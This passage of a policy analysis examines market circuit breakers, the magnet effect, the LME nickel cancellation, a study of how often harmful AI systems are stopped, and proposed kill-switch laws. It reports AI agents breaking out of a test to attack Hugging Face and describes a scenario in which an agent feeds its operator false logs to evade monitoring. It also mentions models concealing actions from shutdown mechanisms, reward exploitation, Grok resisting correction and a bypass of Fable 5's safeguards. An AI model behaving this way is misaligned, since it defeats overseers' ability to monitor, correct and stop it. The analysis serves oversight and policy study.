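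A trigger set in points gets tighter as the index rises, and a trigger set in dollars has the same defect as a treasury grows. The contract suggested earlier for the treasury agent blocks payments once a million dollars has left within an hour. That is 5 percent of a treasury of 20 million dollars, but it would be only 2 percent if the treasury grew to 50 million.

### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock market. A fall of 5 percent in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 percent closed the market for the day.

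According to *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), the index fell 5 percent on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and trading stopped. Within seven minutes of reopening, the index was down 7 percent, the second trigger. On 7 January it hit both triggers again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

The two triggers were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still held shares after the 15-minute halt knew that a small further fall would lock them in until the next day. The American triggers leave six points between the first and second halts, and thirteen between the first halt and closure. Chinese share prices normally move more than American ones, which Chen gives as a reason to set the triggers wider in China, but the regulator set them tighter. *Unintended consequences of market-wide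 circuit breakers in China* finds that the breaker failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

### How a halt can hasten a fall

Traders who expect a halt may sell before it starts, and their selling makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Chen and his co-authors show that it can arise even when no one panics.

In their model, two groups of investors disagree about how much a stock will eventually pay. The optimists borrow to buy more of it. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because they can sell as the price falls and repay what they owe. Once the market closes they cannot sell, and bad news could leave them unable to repay. They therefore refuse to hold shares bought with borrowed money when the market closes. The pessimists have to take those shares, and will do so only at a price they think is fair.

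Suppose, with invented figures, that the optimists value the stock at 100, the pessimists value it at 80, and the pessimists own a tenth of the wealth. In an open market the price is about 98, because it weights both views by wealth. At closure it has to be 80. Optimists who expect this drop start selling early, and the price becomes more volatile as it nears the trigger. If the pessimists owned half the wealth, the open-market price would already be about 90 and would fall less at closure. The effect is therefore strongest when pessimists are few, which Chen and colleagues call surprising.

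A tighter breaker in the model makes very large daily price swings rarer but moderate ones more common. The model also implies that the breaker itself will cause some selling. Data from before the breaker existed leave out this selling, so a designer who uses them to set the threshold will underestimate how often the breaker will trip and may set it too tight.

The 2017 draft assumes that the market stays closed until the end of the trading period. That is much more like China's 7 percent closure than a 15-minute American halt, which leaves an indebted investor unable to trade for only a short time. The draft also assumes a market with no malfunctions that a halt could fix, so a breaker is bound to look bad. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), reaches a more balanced result, in which a breaker can leave investors better or worse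 off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate on mistaken beliefs.

### Does the magnet effect happen?

Chen and his co-authors tested the prediction on trades from 2013 to 2020 in futures contracts that track the S&P 500. Vereckey reports that as the market approached a trigger, volatility and trading volume rose and further falls became more likely. This fits the model, but a market that has just lost 5 percent is usually volatile whether or not a breaker exists, and researchers cannot observe the same fall without one.

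*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, reports the opposite for March 2020. It found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The federation represents exchanges, which have an interest in showing that their safeguards work. A more basic problem is that three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second. There was hardly any trading before those halts in which a magnet effect could have appeared, so the study's main evidence on this point has to come from the fourth halt, on 18 March.

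The Chinese evidence mostly favors the magnet effect. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studies daily limits on how far a single stock may rise. By one measure, the pull of these limits increased six-fold when the index came within 3 percent of the market-wide trigger, though the result rests on a small group of stocks. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) also claims to confirm the effect, because the largest sell orders grew the longer a stock had been hard to trade. That shows pressure builds once people are stuck, which is not quite the same as people selling early to avoid getting stuck.

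*The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes the wider evidence on price limits for single stocks as disputed. It cites a study of the Tehran exchange in which institutions contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors did. If that is right, panic among amateurs does not fully explain the effect, and there is no reason to expect software to be free of it.

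On balance, the effect seems real when a halt is long and the trigger is close, and small or absent when the halt is short and the trigger is far away. A freeze on withdrawals from a lending market counts as a long halt. Suppose the treasury agent's market freezes all withdrawals for 72 hours once 20 percent of deposits have left in a day. A depositor expects leaving to cost her 0.5 percent of her money, and being trapped to cost her 5 percent on average. She should leave as soon as she thinks a freeze is more than 10 percent likely. Each withdrawal makes a freeze more likely for everyone who remains, so the rule can start a run even though it was written to stop one.

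A different trigger may help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading at a set level of volatility instead of a set price, and finds that, in theory, this weakens the magnet effect. Chen would go further and have regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. This trigger would suit the purpose of a halt much better than a set price, but someone would have to decide what counts as disorderly.

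### Nickel, March 2022

On 8 March 2022, the London Metal Exchange (LME) suspended nickel trading at 8:15 a.m. and later cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about 12 billion dollars. Russia, a major nickel producer, had invaded Ukraine two weeks earlier, and Tsingshan, a Chinese metals group, was losing money on a huge short position as the price rose. Nickel had closed at about 48,000 dollars a tonne the day before, then more than doubled to over 100,000 dollars in the early hours of 8 March. The nickel market stayed shut for more than a week.

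The LME said it acted because it believed the price no longer had anything to do with the supply of physical metal, and because it feared a chain of defaults. Traders must post cash, called margin, to cover their losses as prices move. At that morning's prices, the LME's clearing house would have had to demand about $19.7 billion in margin. A clearing house guarantees both sides of each trade, so if several of its members had failed to pay, the losses would have spread to the others.

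These reasons support the pause more strongly than the cancellation. A pause leaves existing trades in place. Suppose a trader sold 1,000 tonnes that morning at 80,000 dollars a tonne and could later have bought them back at 48,000. She would have made 32 million dollars, and the buyer would have lost the same amount. Cancelling the sale returns that money to the buyer at her expense, with no overall gain except to the extent that it prevents defaults that would have hurt other people.

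The LME answered that a pause would have left in place the extreme prices and the resulting debts that threatened its members. This is a serious argument, but the exchange was also protecting its own clearing house, so it was not a neutral judge of which trades should stand. Hyperliquid had a similar conflict of interest when it chose the settlement price for JELLY, though unlike the LME, it profited from its choice.

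Elliott, a hedge fund, sued the London Metal Exchange (LME) for about $456 million in lost profits from cancelled trades, and Jane Street, a trading firm, sued for about $15 million. They argued that the LME had exceeded its powers, acted unfairly and irrationally, and violated their property rights. The High Court in London dismissed both claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The LME's rules let it cancel trades when it considered this appropriate, and the judges held that it had used this power lawfully and did not have to consult the traders who would lose profits.

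The courts decided whether the LME was entitled to act, without judging whether it had chosen the best remedy. A power worded that broadly allows an exchange to make a debatable choice and still be within its rights. The invented company's phrase "in an emergency" would probably give it similar discretion, unless a depositor could show that a consumer law limited it.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the LME 9.2 million pounds in March 2025 for poor systems and controls, not for the cancellation. It was the FCA's first fine against a British exchange. Only fairly junior staff were on duty in the early hours, and the LME had not trained them to recognize a disorderly market or to wake their managers. They had also switched off the *price bands* for nickel, an automatic control that rejects orders too far from the current price, and the price then rose faster. The LME's fixed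 threshold did not hold because the night shift could turn it off.

Exchanges can also cancel trades according to rules set in advance. In the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, some shares briefly traded for a cent. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those just before the crash. They chose that threshold afterwards. Regulators then approved rules that set the percentages in advance, so traders can tell whether a trade is likely to stand.

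### Cancelling a firm's own orders

The flash crash also made regulators worry about firms that use automated trading programs. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) lists the crash among the reasons for safeguards, along with the 2012 failure at Knight Capital, a broker whose runaway algorithms lost more than 440 million dollars in about 45 minutes.

EU law now requires an investment firm that uses trading algorithms to have a *kill functionality*, which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders across the trading venues it is connected to in an emergency. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Trading venues must have a similar function, partly for cases in which a firm's systems fail and it cannot withdraw its own orders.

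This power is much smaller than the LME's. An unexecuted order is only an offer to trade, so withdrawing it takes nothing from anyone. For the same reason, withdrawing it doesn't undo damage from trades already made. If Knight had cancelled its orders after half an hour, it would still have owned everything it had bought by then. And if many firms withdraw their orders at once, the remaining traders may find nobody to trade with, which can make a fall in prices worse.

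The duty is hard to reconcile with an agent that its operator cannot stop. If the treasury agent's keys were sealed in a processor and the company could not give it instructions, a firm under this law could presumably not use it to trade on a European exchange. The firm must be able to withdraw the algorithm's orders even if the algorithm is wise and has a good record, which is a reasonable condition for access to a market that other people depend on.

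### Market-wide limits for AI traders

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the idea of a similar power over a whole market of AI agents in a speech on 30 June 2026. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She was concerned about herding, where many agents respond in the same way to the same event and could all sell at once.

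The Bank was experimenting with simulated markets, together with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, to find out which features of an agent lead to herding. She suggested that this work could also examine remedies, such as including public policy aims in the agents' goals, or adding guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". These guardrails would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human to check everything agents do.

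This was a research question, not a plan. Some headlines made it sound firmer, and CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* treated the speech as a possible shift towards AI-specific rules. The tone had certainly changed. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude and amplify volatility (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

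The steps reported since the speech involve closer monitoring of agents and no new power to halt them. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the head of the FCA told Parliament on 13 October that it was not yet asking for new powers over AI. The FCA also said that its rules for reporting major incidents would cover serious AI failures and near-misses. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in late November the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in the most important financial functions was still limited, and called for safeguards to grow along with the authority that firms give agents. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 22 percent of firms had deployed agents with conditional autonomy and 2 percent with broad autonomy. Only 105 firms answered the full survey, so 2 percent is about two firms.

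There is still time to design a halt before anyone needs it, but "faulty AI models" would be a poor trigger. The committee noted that agents could cause trouble together even if each one did what its owner intended. And when prices are collapsing, nobody can tell within minutes whether the sellers are software, people or both. A price trigger doesn't require anyone to identify the sellers, because it stops everyone.

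A circuit breaker for AI agents may also produce a stronger magnet effect. An agent can continuously calculate its distance from a published threshold and sell within milliseconds, and a thousand copies of one model may all sell at the same moment. This is a guess, but the Bank's simulations could test it if the researchers run them with the breaker switched on. Otherwise they would repeat the mistake that Chen and his co-authors warn about, by choosing a threshold based on how agents behave when no halt is possible.

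### Fixed thresholds or judgment

The American trading halts of March 2020 began automatically when the market fell by an amount that everyone knew in advance, and they ended 15 minutes later without anyone's permission. All trades made before the halts stood. Because nobody chose to halt the market, nobody could have done it to rescue a friend or a losing position. By contrast, the LME decided whether there was an emergency, how long to stay shut and which trades to cancel. It took two courts more than two years to settle that this was lawful.

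The drawback of that restraint is that the halt can respond to the wrong thing. A 7 percent fall triggers it whether a pandemic has made companies less valuable or a broken program is dumping shares. The American breaker stopped a market that may have been working properly, and the Chinese one probably made matters worse. No rule based on the S&P 500 would have caught Knight Capital's errors, which ruined the firm while the index barely moved. A fixed threshold misses more failures when the possible failures are more varied, and an AI agent can fail in ways that nobody has yet listed.

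A poor fit does much less harm if the halt is brief. A false alarm that stops trading for fifteen minutes is a nuisance, while a mistaken cancellation can cost one trader hundreds of millions. It therefore makes sense for fixed thresholds to start short pauses and for people to decide whether to extend them. For the treasury agent, the contract could stop new loans for an hour if the price feed fails or an unusual share of the deposits leaves, and the key holders would have to sign for anything longer. The key holders should not be able to cancel trades, and nobody on the night shift should be able to switch the threshold off.

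## How often harmful AI systems are stopped, and what the law provides

An emergency power only helps if someone uses it in time. To find out how often people stop harmful AI systems, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Of the 1,480 entries it held in May 2026, he used 80 to develop his questions and then applied them to the other 1,400.

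Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read every entry without seeing each other's answers. They judged whether the AI system was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped it, and what could have. Perez settled their disagreements by rules he fixed before applying them to the whole set. He decided disputed cases himself if they involved physical harm or an *agentic* system, meaning one that pursues an objective over several steps with limited supervision. He also dropped 187 entries in which the AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

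In 972 of these cases, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. It kept running, or the harm ran its course.

The exact figure depends on what counts as a stop. Perez excludes withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop. He does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The two cases are hard to distinguish, since both withdrawals came after the harm.

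The models' agreement is also less impressive than it looks. They gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80 percent of cases, but most entries involve no stop, so two careless coders who usually answered "no stop" would often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Perez reports 0.46 for this question, which implies that chance would have produced agreement in about 63 percent of cases. On what could have stopped the system, the models agreed in only 60 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez points out that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates, but this explains the first question's score better than the second's, because answers to the second were more evenly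 spread.

Even when the models agreed, the coding may be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, picked mostly because they were hard or important, and changed his coding of five. The broad finding still holds, because resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86 percent, but his more detailed findings need more caution.

### Who did the stopping

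Developers and other private institutions made 76 of the 241 stops. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. Government agencies and executives ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 stops came from a cutoff inside the system, which is what most people mean by a kill switch.

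Perez concludes that when a harmful AI system is stopped, it is usually an institution that stops it. That describes the database well, but the database is bound to miss many technical stops, because a built-in cutoff that works within a second may prevent any harm and leave nothing to report. The database includes near misses but does not label them consistently, so nobody can say how many there are.

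Companies' unannounced decisions to interrupt their own work are missing for the same reason. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that in February of that year it had rolled back the training of a model that had learned to exploit its reward system, and that in April it had frozen some of its training environments. It had announced neither at the time, so a count of public reports before August would have missed both.

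The 80 percent figure is the share of publicly reported harms that nobody interrupted, so it should not be read as the chance that an AI system will keep running once it starts doing harm. Half the incidents in the catalogue date from 2024 or later, and deepfakes are much more visible than a lender's faulty software.

### Missing authority, missing technology and unused stops

Perez also asked what was missing in the 972 cases without a stop. A stop was possible in principle in all of them, but in 126 it would have required new technology. In 2016, for instance, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras could not tell from a bright sky, and no system at the time would have caught the error.

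In 506 cases the technology existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or require others to use it. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts used it in bail and sentencing decisions for years while critics documented its errors and racial skew. The courts that heard challenges did not halt it, and no institution was responsible for suspending it.

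In the other 340 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. Perez gives the stop rate and the missing element for each type of system, and the number of such cases can be calculated from these by subtraction.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
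| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

The most common reason an agentic system kept running was that people failed to act. In 47 cases a stop was available and nobody used it. Stopping those systems required someone to notice the problem and be willing to press the button. Perez reads these results as showing that agentic systems usually lacked the technical means to be stopped, but that was true of only 35 cases. Better technology might have helped in 30 cases.

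Few incidents in this record closely resemble the treasury agent. Two thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, and of the 30 in which technology was missing, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. Technology was missing more often than authority in agentic incidents, but the reverse was true for economic harms of all kinds, where authority was missing in 128 cases and technology in 11. An agent that loses other people's money belongs to both groups, and there are too few such cases to tell which pattern it would follow.

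The large number of legal gaps also depends on a coding rule. Perez classified deepfakes and similar harms as legal gaps because he thinks the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. He acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, so another reader might call many of these gaps technical. Reclassifying 190 of the 506 cases as technical would make the two kinds of gap equal in number. He has no measure of how far the coders agreed on this distinction, although he reports that his main results hold among incidents on which both models agreed.

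### Are more autonomous systems stopped more often?

People stopped the system in 32 percent of incidents involving agentic systems, 23 percent of those involving systems that assist a human, and 18 percent of the rest. With the type of harm held constant, the odds of a stop were about three times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones. This is surprising if one expects autonomy to make a system harder to stop.

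Perez does not claim to know the reason for the difference. People may be warier of autonomous machines, or the machines may be more dangerous. The difference may also arise because so many of the agentic systems are vehicles, which need permits that a regulator can suspend, as California did with the self-driving company Pony.ai in 2021. No regulator issues permits for treasury agents. The classification by autonomy is also among the least reliable in the study, so the size of the difference is uncertain even if its direction is right.

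Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that seemed to resist being stopped, and neither system behaved much like an agent that plans to avoid being shut down. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

The entries end in May 2026, so they leave out the July intrusion, which Hugging Face stopped before it knew the agents were OpenAI's. In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra because the work did not meet stricter security controls, but it continued developing the model.

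### Seven binding rules in forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, by which he means a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the capacity for one. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem. Counting those thirteen as one would raise the share to seven of 28, or a quarter.

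The seven are the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Most allow a service to be suspended without necessarily stopping the system behind it. Under the Californian law, which is about labels, a provider must revoke a license within 96 hours if the licensee alters a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, but the same system keeps running for everyone else.

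Only the EU Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system in operation. Vietnam's is the most complete. It requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can also require a suspension.

American states have mostly chosen to require reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives that authority the power to stop the model, so an official who learned of an emergency could only contact the company.

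Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each commit in their policies to delaying development or withholding a release in certain circumstances, but Perez finds that none of these policies provides for halting a model that is already running.

### Europe, Korea and the five features

Two provisions of the EU Act matter most for a system in use. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider of a high-risk system to give its human overseers a way to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use of the system if the deployer has reason to think it may present a risk even when used as instructed.

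Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown. The table compares all three provisions with the five features of a limited power.

| Feature | EU, Article 14(4)(e) | EU, Article 26(5) | Korea, Article 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The high-risk system | The deployer's own use | Undefined |
| Holder | The person assigned to oversee the system | The deployer | The head of any central agency |
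| Trigger | The overseer's judgment | Reason to think that proper use may present a risk | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Duration | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Review and restart | None | Notice to the provider or distributor and the authority; no restart rule | The recipient may refuse for good cause; no restart rule |

Under the European provisions, private companies control the stop button that Article 14 requires and decide when to press it. No public authority may use it, though national authorities can order companies to fix, withdraw or recall systems, and the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. In practice, the deployer decides under Article 26(5) whether to stop its own use of a system, guided by the provider's instructions. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger.

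This is weak protection against the problem in his incident record, where available stops went unused. If the law classed the treasury agent as high-risk, the company would have to suspend it on seeing a sufficient risk, but the company earns money while the agent runs and might be slow to see one. The duties can also fall on the wrong company. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider in law, even though the company that trained the underlying model may still be the only one able to switch that model off.

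Korea does better on the trigger, because an official outside the company decides whether harm is imminent, but worse on almost everything else. Under this article, the science minister may recommend, but not require, that developers build in an emergency shutdown, so an agency could order a company to use a switch it never built. Any agency head can make the request, so no particular official has to be prepared to make it. A newer Korean law on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to correct a violation after an investigation, but that process is far too slow for an emergency.

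The Korean trigger is also limited to harm to people's lives or bodies. Even if the treasury agent lost all $20 million of its depositors' money, no Korean official would gain the power to stop it.

None of the three provisions sets a time limit or specifies when the system may run again. This is perhaps natural for a button on a machine, since the operator wants to restart it and will do so as soon as it is safe. The omission is more serious when a government orders the shutdown, because the official who ends the shutdown takes the blame if something goes wrong, while the company bears the cost of continuing it.

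California's PAUSE Act, a chatbot bill that never passed, came closer to a limited power than any of these laws. It would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying to a user who had twice expressed a crisis within 72 hours. The pause would have lasted until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do. The power was limited to one conversation, with a defined trigger and a condition for restarting. Its weakness was that the moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator.

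### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal for stopping AI systems is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to take any of these steps.

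According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and the government would have no switch and no direct access to the company's servers. The company would also have to preserve the model and its operating records, tell affected users where practicable and confirm to the government that it had complied. Officials could inspect its premises to check. A company that disobeyed would face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

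The secretary could give such an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A draft of the bill dated 13 July lists four kinds:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system kills at least ten people or does at least 100 million dollars of economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
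- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The damage threshold is high and fairly easy to apply, at least once the damage is done. The last item's threshold is lower and harder to apply. Read literally, it covers a customer service model that has learned to flatter people, because nobody intended flattery to be its goal. The bill's examples are much graver, such as a system that gains unauthorized access to its own *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they are only examples. The main restraint on the secretary would be the requirement that any action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

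The trigger may also be too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke failures, or other structured testing. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill did not apply. A court might rule that an attack on an outside company is no longer part of a test, but it would be better to settle the question in the bill's text.

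A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. These are real protections, but a company could lose several days of business before anyone independent reviewed the case.

The order would have no end date, and the bill does not state what a company must show to get it lifted. The secretary must report to Congress on each order, but the order can continue without a vote in Congress. A short limit, such as seven days, with a judge's approval for anything longer, would hinder the government little in a real emergency, since it would have a week to collect its evidence.

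Lieu's supporters expect companies to gain from the bill. In a release from Rep. Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers able to monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from those that cannot. In the terms used earlier for lending markets, he thinks the standing cost of the power is negative. He may be right about hospitals and banks, which already want someone to call when software fails. His argument is less obviously right for a power that a cabinet secretary can use with no end date.

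The bill covers only businesses that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, so it would not cover the treasury agent's company. But the company that supplies the agent's language model might well qualify, so an order to that company could still stop the agent from making decisions.

### Two more proposals, and where they stood

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), it would require developers of advanced AI systems to install a kill switch and would make them, not the federal government, responsible for using it. This avoids the danger of an official shutting down a model for political reasons. It also means there would be no government order to time-limit or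 appeal. But the act would do little about the cases in Perez's record in which somebody could have stopped a system and chose not to.

On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast route that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul blocked it. Paul said such an open-ended rule could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyze prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay. Paul's objection to the bill's scope is a good one, but a threshold like the House bill's would address most of it.

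In California, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. A governor can direct state agencies this way, but requiring private companies to build a switch would normally take a statute. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill, S.B. 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative under their control, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

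None of the federal bills moved quickly. The day before Kennedy's attempt, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence or Josh Hawley's safety bill. Perez wrote in early October that the AI Kill Switch Act had gone to a House subcommittee and that Congress had enacted no law for stopping AI systems. In mid-November, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology still described the Lieu bill, Senate bill S. 5417, another House bill from Representative Kean and Newsom's order as recent proposals.

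### Who decides, and what to switch off

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who may use them, what they turn off or when their use is justified. The Lieu bill is quite clear about who may act, and it lists what the secretary can order. It is much less clear about when, because "a goal that is not intended" could describe a catastrophe or an ordinary bug.

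In *AI Kill Switches*, Georgetown researchers Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) recommend the least disruptive intervention that will halt an incident. An official must know where the incident comes from, who controls the relevant switch, how to reach them and how to check that the stop worked. A network operator can block one address or thousands, and a data center can disconnect one chip or the whole building. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking one account may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once.

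Using the narrowest measure is the right aim, but finding it takes time. Suppose an agent is doing $200,000 of damage an hour. Shutting down the model it uses would stop it immediately but cost other customers $3 million. Blocking only the agent's account would cost others $100,000, but finding the account would take ten hours, during which the agent would do another $2 million of damage. The narrow measure is cheaper, at $2.1 million in total. If the agent were doing more than $290,000 of damage an hour, shutting down the model would be cheaper.

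An official who doesn't know the rate of damage could start with a broad order and narrow it as the facts come in. This works only if a rule forces the narrowing, for example by ending the order after a day for every user whom the government has not connected to the incident. The Lieu bill allows a graduated response but does not require officials to revisit it.

Some agents have no single off switch. Perez lists six places where somebody could intervene: the language model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control these places. If the model's provider cuts off access, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the agent loses one tool, it may find another. None of these interventions recalls a payment the agent has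 already sent.

### Why nobody can simply pull the plug

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that American authorities could not lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI system fast enough. The report places cutting power last among six escalating responses, after monitoring, revoking the agent's credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the data center and cutting its network connections. It is the least precise of the six and the most expensive.

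Cutting the power may not work. Data centers have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so an agent could be in many more places, which are smaller and harder to spot. If the companies involved refuse to help, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, which takes time. They exclude agents that can copy themselves elsewhere faster than anyone can find them, since cutting the power is unlikely to stop those.

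The scenario involves a moderately dangerous system on hardware that somebody can identify. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data center. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, and creates credentials that nobody has fully listed. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer cannot help, because the license gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines.

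The Lieu bill would probably fail in this case. The firm is likely to earn too little to be covered. The developer may be covered, but it could not obey an order to shut down an agent on someone else's machines. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. That criticism seems right for an agent like this one.

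Perez would address this by requiring a means of stopping an agent at each place where somebody can halt it, and by creating an emergency power to give orders to the companies that own the infrastructure. In the example, officials could then order the data center's operator to act directly. They could also give orders to any other data center, including one whose customers had done nothing wrong, and a single data center may serve hundreds of customers who have never heard of the agent. Such an order should name the machines it covers and expire within days unless a judge renews it.

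## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government used export law to cut off all users' access to two Anthropic models, by treating access to a model as an export. Congress had passed no law for suspending AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in a House committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

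Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and separate programs called classifiers blocked requests to it that looked dangerous.

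Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next few days from sources on both sides. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a way past some of the safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., by the company's account, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

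### How a limit on foreigners became total

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world and "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He did not order Anthropic to switch anything off, and American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

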